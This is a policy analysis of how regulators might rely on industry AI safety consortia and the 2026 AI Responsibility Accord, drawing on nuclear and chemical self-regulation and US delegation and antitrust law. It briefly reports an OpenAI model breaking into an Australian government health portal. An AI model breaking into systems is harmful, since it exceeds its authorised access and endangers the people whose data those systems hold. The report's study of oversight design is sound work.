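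The Accord requires less of competitors than SAFA would. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg thinks each company should answer for the safety of its own products. The Accord mostly works that way, since each signatory sets up its own controls and finds its own auditor. SAFA would be a consortium, whereas the Accord relies on auditors who each work for a single firm. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

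The original text contained no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the signatories and agreed dates for the four layers of control. The dates appear here beside the layers they apply to. The details come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Dates agreed in December |
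|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to computer systems | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
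| External auditor or evaluator | To assess whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | To receive the internal and external reports and make sure that the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The White House statement names SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI. The wording is weakest for the board review, where the companies say only that they "will aim to" hold a meeting (quoted in CNA, 2026).

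A company that misses these dates faces no legal penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but The National Law Review points out that it creates no legal duty, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets up no government certification. The Accord also doesn't state who qualifies as an auditor, how the auditor should test or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. The signatories did accept that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

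Each company will hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so until then the auditor may have no agreed standard to test against. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord prescribes no common test method, so even in February six auditors could be applying six sets of standards. SAFA might have supplied the standards and a way to certify auditors, but the companies will have chosen their auditors first unless it launches and begins certifying within weeks.

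The deadlines still improve on the September text, which had no dates, because an outsider can check on 1 January whether each company has an auditor. But a company could meet every deadline in the table before its auditor had tested any controls.

The task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is the closest thing the Accord has to a supervisor. Trump announced it on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around 1 February 2027, just after the last of the companies' deadlines. It could cover which companies kept their promises, though the Accord does not require this.

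Some signatories have made similar promises abroad. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic joined eight other companies and six governments in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the US government did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

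### Who could act as the relying regulator

CAISI is the obvious candidate in the United States because it already tests frontier models. Its small budget is an obstacle, but its lack of authority is a more basic one. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary vetting, in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CAISI therefore has no requirements of its own that a company could use an industry finding to help meet.

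The government can use export controls to obstruct a particular model, as happened to Anthropic in June. But those controls don't give any agency a procedure for examining an industry programme and deciding whether to accept its findings.

Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would create a regulator that might rely on an industry consortium to verify safety. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) found that each would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

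The FRONTIER Act would give private assessors the clearest role. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four other sponsors. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to *What They're Saying* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The under secretary could license independent organisations to assess companies' practices and their responses to the risks they detect. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

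These licensed assessors are called independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the bill, wants them to compete and to be held accountable for real-world results. He argues that such a market can keep up with technology that changes faster than any law. Competition could encourage better tests, but it could also encourage leniency if developers choose their own verifier. Much would then depend on whether the under secretary was willing to revoke licences.

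The bill would also make the government compete with SAFA in deciding who is fit to audit a frontier developer. When granting a licence, the under secretary could treat SAFA's certificate as evidence of competence, or ignore it and examine every applicant afresh. SAFA might itself apply to become a verification organisation, which would create a conflict of interest because it would also be certifying its competitors.

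*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. The new version would keep stronger state laws in force and add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that the bill's text was still unpublished.

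The other two proposals would have the government do more of the checking itself. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for certain harms their models cause. Two Democrats and a Republican released its outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer.

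Government evaluators could still use industry findings to decide where to look first. Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose own bill would mandate reviews by the National Security Agency, argues that private testers can help developers but cannot replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. The argument about clearances is strong for tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons, but much weaker for checking whether a company's monitoring system is switched on.

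Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and both parties have shown interest in rules for frontier models. But with a Republican president in office, the scope and timing of any law are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

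Australia may get there first. On 10 November 2026, months after an OpenAI model broke into a government health portal, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Companies would have to:

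- keep security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- report incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as the standards change.

But the government has published no draft law, start date or threshold for which companies the law would cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The announcement also does not specify who would carry out the independent evaluations. If Australia accepted tests that an American body had already overseen, its regulator would have much less work to do, but it would depend on an organisation it had no power to supervise. The Council on Foreign Relations' contributors expect allied governments to resist treating an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards.

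### Where the arrangements fall on the scale of reliance

The table shows where each arrangement falls on the five-degree scale set out earlier. For proposals, it shows where they would fall if they took effect as their backers have described them.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Degree of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating since 2023 | None, because it issues no findings on individual firms |
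| Accord audits | Promised; companies must hire auditors by 31 December | Findings as information, if the companies share the reports |
| SAFA | Planned; not launched | Findings as information, until a law gives them more weight |
| Hassabis proposal and Treasury plan | Proposed in July; federal plan stalled | Self-regulatory organisation under federal supervision |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; under revision | Findings as information if the under secretary judges compliance; deemed compliance if the verifier's approval settles it |
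| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Proposed | Findings as information at most, because the government would do its own checks |
| Australia's regulator | Announced; no draft law | Undecided until the law says who evaluates and what their findings count for |

The plans for SAFA moved a long way down this scale between July and September. Hassabis had wanted a federally supervised body whose review would eventually be required to do business in the United States. The companies are now building one whose findings no agency has to act on. Its tests could be just as good, but a developer could ignore the results without breaking any federal law.

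### A programme ahead of its regulator

INPO also started work before its regulator, the NRC, had settled on a training rule. But the NRC already licensed every plant and could inspect them all, so it was able to get the industry's pledge in return for postponing the rule, and it could check INPO's work in the meantime.

No federal agency could make that bargain with SAFA today. An agency can read whatever the companies choose to share, but it cannot insist on watching a SAFA review or reading an Accord auditor's report. It also has no rule it could offer to postpone and no mandatory checks that an industry certificate could replace. If it declines to recognise a SAFA certificate, the company loses no legal right. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws, but those laws do not give any federal agency these powers.

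Starting early could still help a later regulator. If SAFA opens in 2027 and Congress creates a regulator two years later, officials could judge SAFA on its record, much as the NRC looked at programmes INPO had already accredited. They would need to know which models SAFA's auditors had passed, what the auditors had tested and what went wrong afterwards. SAFA's founders could decide now to keep those records and hand them over, but nothing in the reported plans shows that they have decided to.

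The early choices will also be hard to undo. By the time a regulator arrives, auditors may have built their businesses around SAFA's certificate, and developers may have designed their controls to fit its threshold for a frontier model. The regulator could then find it easier to adopt those definitions than to write better ones, even if the threshold excluded a dangerous model. The White House has strengthened SAFA's position by asking the companies to agree on standards before the government gets more involved.

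## Deciding whether a programme is fit to rely on

A future frontier AI regulator would have to decide how much weight SAFA's findings deserve. Experience in nuclear power and chemicals suggests six tests for any such programme:

1. Members suffer from one another's failures, so they have a reason to want strict reviews.
2. The programme covers every firm that could cause serious harm.
3. A firm that fails a review or ignores its findings loses something it values.
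4. The findings, including the bad ones, reach the regulator.
5. The regulator can check the programme's work and take over if it fails.
6. If the regulator gives the programme a trial and it fails, the harm is tolerable.

A programme can make up for some weaknesses. A company that cares little about its industry's reputation may still obey the rules if it would lose customers if expelled. But goodwill can't replace reports to the regulator, independent checks or a limit on the harm, because a regulator needs these most when goodwill is gone.

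### What Responsible Care did for chemical plants

The best statistical evidence comes from Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US chemical trade association launched Responsible Care five years later and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no emission limits. Each firm chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive.

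Chemical firms suffered from one another's accidents. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share value. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 per cent, and after the launch it was negligible.

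That last figure should worry a regulator. The improvement came mainly because accidents at member firms hurt the rest of the industry less than before. Barnett and King suggest that members had become better at informing the public before and after accidents. If so, the programme protected firms from the consequences of one another's failures, whether or not it prevented any. A programme that reassures people well can therefore give its members less reason to police each other.

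In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They used data on the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. In one statistical model, members improved more slowly than non-members. In a second model, which removed fixed differences between firms, membership had no significant effect. The second model's estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence either way. King and Lenox are confident only that membership did not speed up improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade,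 so a member could easily have cited its own falling emissions as proof that the programme worked.

If the Environmental Protection Agency had rewarded membership with fewer inspections, it would have reduced its scrutiny of firms that, on average, polluted more than their peers. Persuading risky firms to join is therefore not enough, because some may join to avoid scrutiny.

King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the programme's requirements, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". They contrast the association with INPO, which had the NRC's backing. The lack of sanctions fits what happened in both industries, but two cases can't rule out other explanations. King and Lenox point out that nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition between them.

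### Why pollution and accidents came out differently

Comparing members with non-members is hard because firms choose whether to join. A company that expects trouble cutting its emissions might join for help or protection, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking at each firm's other plants. Political pressure on a plant in New Jersey might push its owner to join Responsible Care, but it shouldn't directly change emissions at the same company's plant in Louisiana. Comparing firms whose membership differs because of such outside pressure tests the programme more fairly.

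The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft with fewer plants found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in some models and no clear change in others. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

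The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 per cent reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66.

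Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give reasons to doubt the larger figure. An accident counted if it caused at least one death or three hospital admissions. Member plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 at other plants, so the benefit appears only after statistical adjustment. The model implies that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the non-member rate. Members may well have run more dangerous plants, but that is a large gap for this difference to explain. The overall effect was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, though perhaps far fewer than 69 per cent.

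Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by comparing each improvement's cost to a firm with its benefit. Preventing accidents lowers a firm's liability and insurance costs, and managers can do much of it by being more attentive. Responsible Care encouraged this by requiring safety self-audits and making chief executives answer to their peers. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and the firm might get nothing back for cutting pollutants that the law did not restrict.

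This explanation is plausible, and a regulator can apply it by asking, for each of a programme's requirements, whether a firm would gain or lose money by meeting it. The regulator can then give the programme more credit where safety pays for itself and keep its own checks where safety only costs money. A single verdict on Responsible Care as a whole would have been wrong about either accidents or pollution.

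The industry later strengthened the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King describes new outside verification and a system for disciplining firms, and credits his research with Lenox for part of the change. He adds that members became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), which covered 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010, found that mandatory certification had no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, a regulator shouldn't assume that hiring certifiers will repair a weak programme.

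### When the NRC chose a rule

The NRC has had to decide several times whether an industry initiative could take the place of a rule. In 1986 it accepted a programme that nuclear utilities had drawn up to keep workers who were drunk or on drugs away from their plants. Plants applied the programme unevenly, particularly random drug testing, and in 1989 the NRC issued a fitness-for-duty rule that made random testing compulsory at every plant. The unevenness was the deciding factor, because good testing at most plants does not protect against an impaired operator at one of the others.

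The NRC also ended up regulating maintenance, but it left the industry a large role. Plants had been improving their maintenance voluntarily, but they were not required to continue or to measure whether it worked. In 1991 the NRC made it a legal requirement to monitor whether maintenance was effective and let plants choose their methods. The industry then wrote guidance on how to comply, which the NRC accepted as a satisfactory way to meet the rule. The NRC could therefore use the industry's expertise and still enforce the rule if a plant stopped trying.

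The NRC left groundwater protection voluntary. In the mid-2000s several plants discovered that they had leaked tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into the ground. The industry set up an initiative to monitor groundwater and report leaks, and the NRC sent inspectors to check whether plants were carrying it out. Relying on a voluntary initiative was reasonable because binding rules already limited plants' radioactive releases, and the known leaks had exposed the public to doses far below those limits. If a plant neglected the initiative, the likely harm was small and the NRC could still enforce the limits.

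In a fourth case, NRC staff had concluded that a rule on the risks of reactors during shutdown would be a justified safety improvement. The Commission dropped the rule because it judged existing industry practice adequate, according to *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2000), a memorandum from the Commission's secretary. The memorandum also says that no enforcement would be appropriate. The Commission may have been right about industry practice at the time, but it had no requirement to enforce if a plant later abandoned that practice.

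### The guidelines the NRC never adopted

NRC staff tried to turn such decisions into a general procedure. In *The Use by Industry of Voluntary Initiatives in the Regulatory Process*, Travers (1999), the agency's senior staff official, proposed that voluntary initiatives could replace or supplement regulation except where "adequate protection" was at stake. Adequate protection is the minimum level of safety that the NRC must ensure regardless of cost. Travers thought voluntary initiatives were unsuitable for this because they rest on commitments instead of requirements. Most participants at a 1998 public meeting agreed, including people from industry and environmental groups, as did the NRC's chairman in a published vote (NRC, 1999).

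Travers wanted the guidelines to cover nine matters, including which issues qualified, what role NRC staff would play, what the public could see, and how the agency would track commitments, inspect plants and take enforcement action. Travers's model was a project on cracking inside boiling water reactors. Every owner of such a reactor joined, and each promised to follow the project's guidelines or tell the NRC where its plant departed from them. The work also fell under the quality-assurance programmes that plants must have by law. The project therefore did well on coverage, reporting and the regulator's ability to check.

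Under the draft that the NRC (2000) released for comment, the agency would first decide whether an issue was worth pursuing, then whether to accept the industry's proposal for resolving it. If the two sides could not agree, the NRC could send plants a formal letter or write a rule. It could also take enforcement action where an initiative served to meet existing requirements. The commissioners insisted that staff inform them whenever an initiative was approved or rejected, which would have made it harder for reliance to grow unnoticed.

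Hardly anyone liked the proposed guidelines. Public Citizen's *Comments on the Proposed Guidelines for Including Industry Initiatives* called the policy an "abrogation of the Commission's duty". Entergy, a utility, told the NRC that informal contacts with the industry worked well and that the guidelines were unnecessary. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had already warned the NRC against using initiatives to impose new requirements without the analysis that a rule would need. In August 2001 the Commission let its staff withdraw the proposal. Vietti-Cook (2001) recorded the decision in another *Staff Requirements* memorandum but gave no reason for it.

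Travers's exclusion of adequate protection is still a good starting point, and so is a warning about the regulator's workload. Travers expected initiatives to save the NRC work overall. But if a plant failed to carry one out, the agency would have to show that the failure mattered for safety, whereas under a rule it need only show a violation. An initiative can therefore create more work for the regulator than a rule would if firms don't keep their word.

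### Would one developer's disaster hurt them all?

Simpson and colleagues draw eight lessons for AI, four from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators. Their evidence includes regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can use developers' expertise and resources to address emerging risks.

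However, both of the chosen cases are successes, and in both industries a government agency could already ground aircraft or shut down plants. Successes show what a good consortium can do, but a regulator also has to study disappointments, such as Responsible Care's record on pollution, to learn what separates a good consortium from a bad one.

Frontier developers have some reason to fear one another's failures. Australia's planned safeguards followed a break-in by an OpenAI model but would cover every frontier company operating there. A worse incident could presumably bring stricter rules in more countries. A firm can also suffer from a competitor's mistakes in the market. Barnett and King cite research which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than theirs did.

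But competition can also discourage caution. When export controls led Anthropic to disable two models in June, its customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. By contrast, a utility rarely gains customers when a distant nuclear plant shuts down. An AI developer that skips a slow safety test may also release its model first and keep the extra revenue, while the whole industry shares the blame if something goes wrong. Each developer therefore has a stronger interest in its competitors' caution than in its own. A consortium could correct this by requiring every member to complete the same test before release, but only if it can enforce the requirement.

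Firms outside the consortium weaken the argument further. They can cause a disaster that damages every member, and peer pressure within the consortium will not affect them. They may also win business from members that accept delays, which gives members a reason to ask for easier tests.

The argument is weakest for the largest harms. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so an accident that bankrupts a developer and one that kills a million people threaten its shareholders with much the same financial loss, though its staff may care a great deal about the difference. Fear of a shared disaster is also usually strongest after one has happened, and INPO and Responsible Care both followed disasters. If the first AI disaster is irreversible, learning from it will come too late to help the people it harms.

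Shared harm thus gives a regulator reason to expect some useful work from an AI consortium, particularly on incidents that embarrass everyone and cost little to prevent, but not enough reason to stop checking.

### Frontier developers on the other five tests

Coverage of developers is poor. SAFA's founders expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round, and an American consortium can't compel foreign developers to join. Mitch and colleagues think that whoever writes a voluntary AI security certificate would probably keep its requirements lenient to avoid putting companies off. A legal duty on every developer above a set level of capability would remove this trade-off between broad membership and strict requirements, as the fitness-for-duty rule did for nuclear plants.

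Neither the Accord nor the known plans for SAFA include a sanction that would clearly hurt. Expulsion from SAFA would hurt a developer if customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership. Until they do, a developer could leave and lose little besides some goodwill.

Reporting to the government is voluntary too, but that would be the easiest weakness to fix. The companies could immediately make the same promise as the reactor owners, to follow the common guidelines or tell the government where they depart from them. A regulator would also need the names of models that failed a review and of those that developers withdrew before the review finished, because it could learn little from a list of passes alone.

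CAISI can check only the models that developers choose to share. If the industry programme collapsed, the government would have no binding limits comparable to those on radioactive releases, which allowed the NRC to risk relying on voluntary groundwater monitoring.

The last test, whether the harm from a failed trial is tolerable, depends on what the regulator puts on trial. If a common format for incident reports worked badly when developers tried it, the regulator could change it within months. It would be far riskier to let an industry review replace government tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Once someone has stolen or published a model, nobody can reliably recall the copies. Mitch and colleagues suggest that government-led regimes and strict standards may be warranted if decision-makers believe frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm. Travers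 drew a similar line at adequate protection.

A regulator would also learn little about the risk of catastrophe from a trial. Suppose six developers take part for two years, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe under a good programme and 0.3 per cent under a bad one (these figures are invented). The bad programme raises the chance of at least one catastrophe over the trial from about 1.2 to 3.5 per cent, a serious increase. Yet about 96 in 100 trials of the bad programme would still end without a catastrophe, the same result a good programme would usually produce. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had data on 304 accidents over nearly 24,000 plant-years and still could not estimate precisely how much Responsible Care had helped. An AI regulator would therefore have to judge a trial by its own inspections, not the accident record.

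On this evidence, a US regulator could use SAFA's findings as information once it receives them, and could try the programme on matters where mistakes can be reversed. It should not yet give up any check on catastrophic risks. The table compares frontier AI with the two older programmes.

| Test | INPO's training accreditation | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier developers in December 2026 |
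|---|---|---|---|
| Members suffer from one another's failures | Yes | Yes after Bhopal, but much less once the programme began | Partly: new rules could hit them all, but competitors can also gain |
| Every risky firm is covered | Yes, at operating plants | No: about one firm in ten, with a third of facilities | No |
| Sanctions hurt | Yes, with the NRC behind them | No: the association expelled nobody | No |
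| Findings reach the regulator | Mostly | No: firms sent self-assessments to their trade association | No duty to share them |
| The regulator can check and replace the programme | Yes | Partly: agencies enforced their own rules but not the programme's codes | No: CAISI can test models but cannot demand access |
| The harm from a failed trial is tolerable | Yes, while the NRC licenses operators itself | Mostly, because government rules stayed in force | Only where mistakes are reversible |

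## Checking what the law lets a regulator delegate

Even if a programme passed all six tests, a regulator would need legal authority to rely on it. US law lets an agency use a private body's findings fairly freely, but it sets much stricter conditions on letting that body bind anyone.

Suppose a consortium reports that a model failed a safety test by helping with biological weapons. If the regulator studies the report and then blocks the release, the regulator has made the decision, using the report as evidence. If the law automatically blocks the release because of the consortium's finding, the consortium is using government power, possibly against a competitor of its members.

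### Private findings as evidence

In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that agencies may ask outside parties for facts and advice, but presumed that agencies may not delegate their decisions to them unless Congress has clearly allowed it. The NRC's use of INPO accreditation stays within this limit because the NRC can enforce the training rule it adopted after losing in court to Public Citizen.

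The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, for example, is a private corporation that polices US thoroughbred racing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). One of its rules limits how often a jockey may strike a horse. If the corporation penalises a jockey after watching a video of the race, an FTC judge can watch the same video and decide the case afresh. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) argues that in such a case the corporation has in practice only made a recommendation.

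An AI regulator could do the same only if it had the equivalent of the video, which would be the test questions, the model's answers and access to the version the consortium tested. A regulator that receives only a certificate can lawfully give it some weight but can't re-examine the finding.

### When a private body may bind firms

The private nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that government may not give a private body unsupervised public power. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that two coal cases set its limits. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers set wages and hours for the whole industry, including smaller competitors. In 1940 it upheld a law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

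The Court applied the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service in poor and rural areas, and a private company makes the financial projections used to set their contributions. The Court upheld the arrangement because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections before they take effect. The challengers objected that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work, but the Court answered that the agency's approval was enough "regardless of how freely given".

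An AI regulator could therefore meet this constitutional test while approving safety rules it had barely read, but it would need to examine them much more closely to find out whether they worked. The FCC's company does accounting and makes no policy. A court might also expect more supervision of an AI body, because deciding how much help with a weapon is too much is a policy choice.

The horse-racing cases deal with a private body that does make policy. Under the original 2020 law, the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the private body's choice. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2022 that this put the private body above the agency. Congress then let the FTC repeal, add to and modify the rules, and the appeals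 courts that have since considered the amended law have accepted the private rule-writing. A law creating an AI body should likewise let the supervising agency replace a rule simply because the agency disagrees with it.

Those courts disagree about enforcement. The corporation can investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC first. The Sixth Circuit upheld these powers in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025). The FTC can review any penalty afresh and suspend it in the meantime, and the judges thought it could also make rules requiring the corporation to get permission before acting. Because the challengers had asked the court to strike down the law in all its applications, the government only had to show that some of them were valid.

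The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in June 2026, in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026). The judges reasoned that reviewing a penalty does not give the FTC control over the investigation, search and charge that came before it. In one case, the corporation fined someone $55,000 and banned her from racing for 48 months, and she settled before the FTC had ruled. By June, the corporation had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. The judges also held that the FTC could not fix the law by making rules, because Congress had given the enforcement powers to the private corporation.

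The Justice Department has asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision, and the request was still pending on 8 September 2026. Until the Court settles the matter, Congress would be wise to design an AI body that could survive the stricter view. Duncan contrasts the FTC's weak position with the powers that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) holds over FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. Adapted to AI, the statute itself would let the supervising agency:

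- investigate developers and enforce the rules on its own initiative;
- halt or change the private body's investigations, and approve searches and penalties in advance;
- decide alone whether to take a developer to court;
- remove the body's directors for cause, or withdraw its recognition altogether.

Even this might not be enough, because the Fifth Circuit expressly left open whether FINRA's own arrangement is constitutional.

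*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) tested part of what the law lets a regulator delegate. FINRA had tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage, through an expedited hearing. The law firm Sidley (2024) reports that the D.C. Circuit found Alpine likely to win its argument that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, explains that the judges treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it would force the company to close its securities business, which a later SEC ruling could not undo. The rest of FINRA's proceeding could go ahead for the time being, according to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*. The ruling was only preliminary, but it shows that letting a private body impose irreversible penalties without prior government review is legally risky.

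If developers had to belong to an AI body to release models, expelling a developer would stop it from releasing them, so the expulsion should wait for the agency's review. It is less clear whether a short suspension of one model should wait, since the company could resume sales afterward but might have lost its lead. Waiting could be dangerous if criminals were already using the model, so the agency needs its own power to suspend a model immediately and staff who can judge the evidence within hours.

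In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes a division of work that mostly fits these rulings. The industry body would examine developers and impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the agency would handle major violations that might warrant suspensions or large fines. His earlier essay went further, suggesting that the industry body could itself suspend a model and that minor rule changes, such as updated test benchmarks, could take effect before the agency reviewed them. That would help rules keep up with AI, but it is legally riskier. The agency could get most of the speed by approving in advance how far the body may adjust a test.

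Congress could also give the government so much control over the body that it would no longer be private. Courts have treated Amtrak, the passenger rail company, as part of the government because Congress created it for public purposes and the government appoints most of its board. If a court took the same view of an AI body, anyone with significant authority there would have to be appointed as a federal officer, which by default requires nomination by the president and the Senate's consent. Thomas would reduce this risk by letting the supervising agency veto directors but not choose them.

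### What competitors may agree on

The nondelegation doctrine does not restrict SAFA as its founders have planned it, because no law would give its decisions force. But the lack of government supervision leaves SAFA more exposed to antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers would take on legal risk by agreeing to delay their models together, though each may delay its own for as long as it likes.

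Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety, and left that argument to Congress. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

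A consortium can also break the law by using a safety standard to keep out a competitor. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust liability, even though many governments routinely adopted the association's code. This should concern SAFA's founders, who expect to set the evaluation threshold while Meta and many open-source developers are outside the consortium. If customers or agencies required SAFA's certificate, an excluded developer could argue that its competitors had shut it out of the market.

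The table gives a rough guide to the risk without an exemption. The result in any real case would depend on the details.

| What developers do together | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to delay releases or limit training | High | Customers get fewer or later products, and safety is a weak defence |
| Exclude a competitor from a certificate that buyers require | High | The competitor may lose its market |
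| Exchange prices or planned release dates | High | They could use the information to compete less |
| Agree not to release any model that fails a common test | Uncertain | The test may help buyers to judge quality, but the agreement also restricts supply |
| Publish shared test methods and let each company decide what to release | Low | Companies still compete on products and timing |
| Share reports of attacks and safety incidents | Low, if they leave out commercial plans | The information helps each company to fix its own systems |

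The uncertain case matters most for reliance, because a consortium may need such an agreement to stop members from skipping a slow test. Open membership, published criteria and appeals to people with no stake in the result would make the agreement easier to defend. A 2004 federal law limits the damages that a standards body must pay if it follows open and balanced procedures and notifies the government, but the law doesn't protect the companies taking part.

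Congress could remove most of the doubt by creating an antitrust exemption. Thomas observes that FINRA can coordinate standards among more than 3,000 competing firms because its role is set out in statute. The exemption should cover only conduct that the agency supervises. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private wire connections to two outside dealers without giving the dealers a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and the Supreme Court allowed the antitrust claim.

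The president could act sooner under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry. Thomas suggests using it to sponsor a voluntary agreement under which developers would form an early version of the industry body. The government must first determine that there is a threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies then have a defence against antitrust claims over actions covered by the agreement. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

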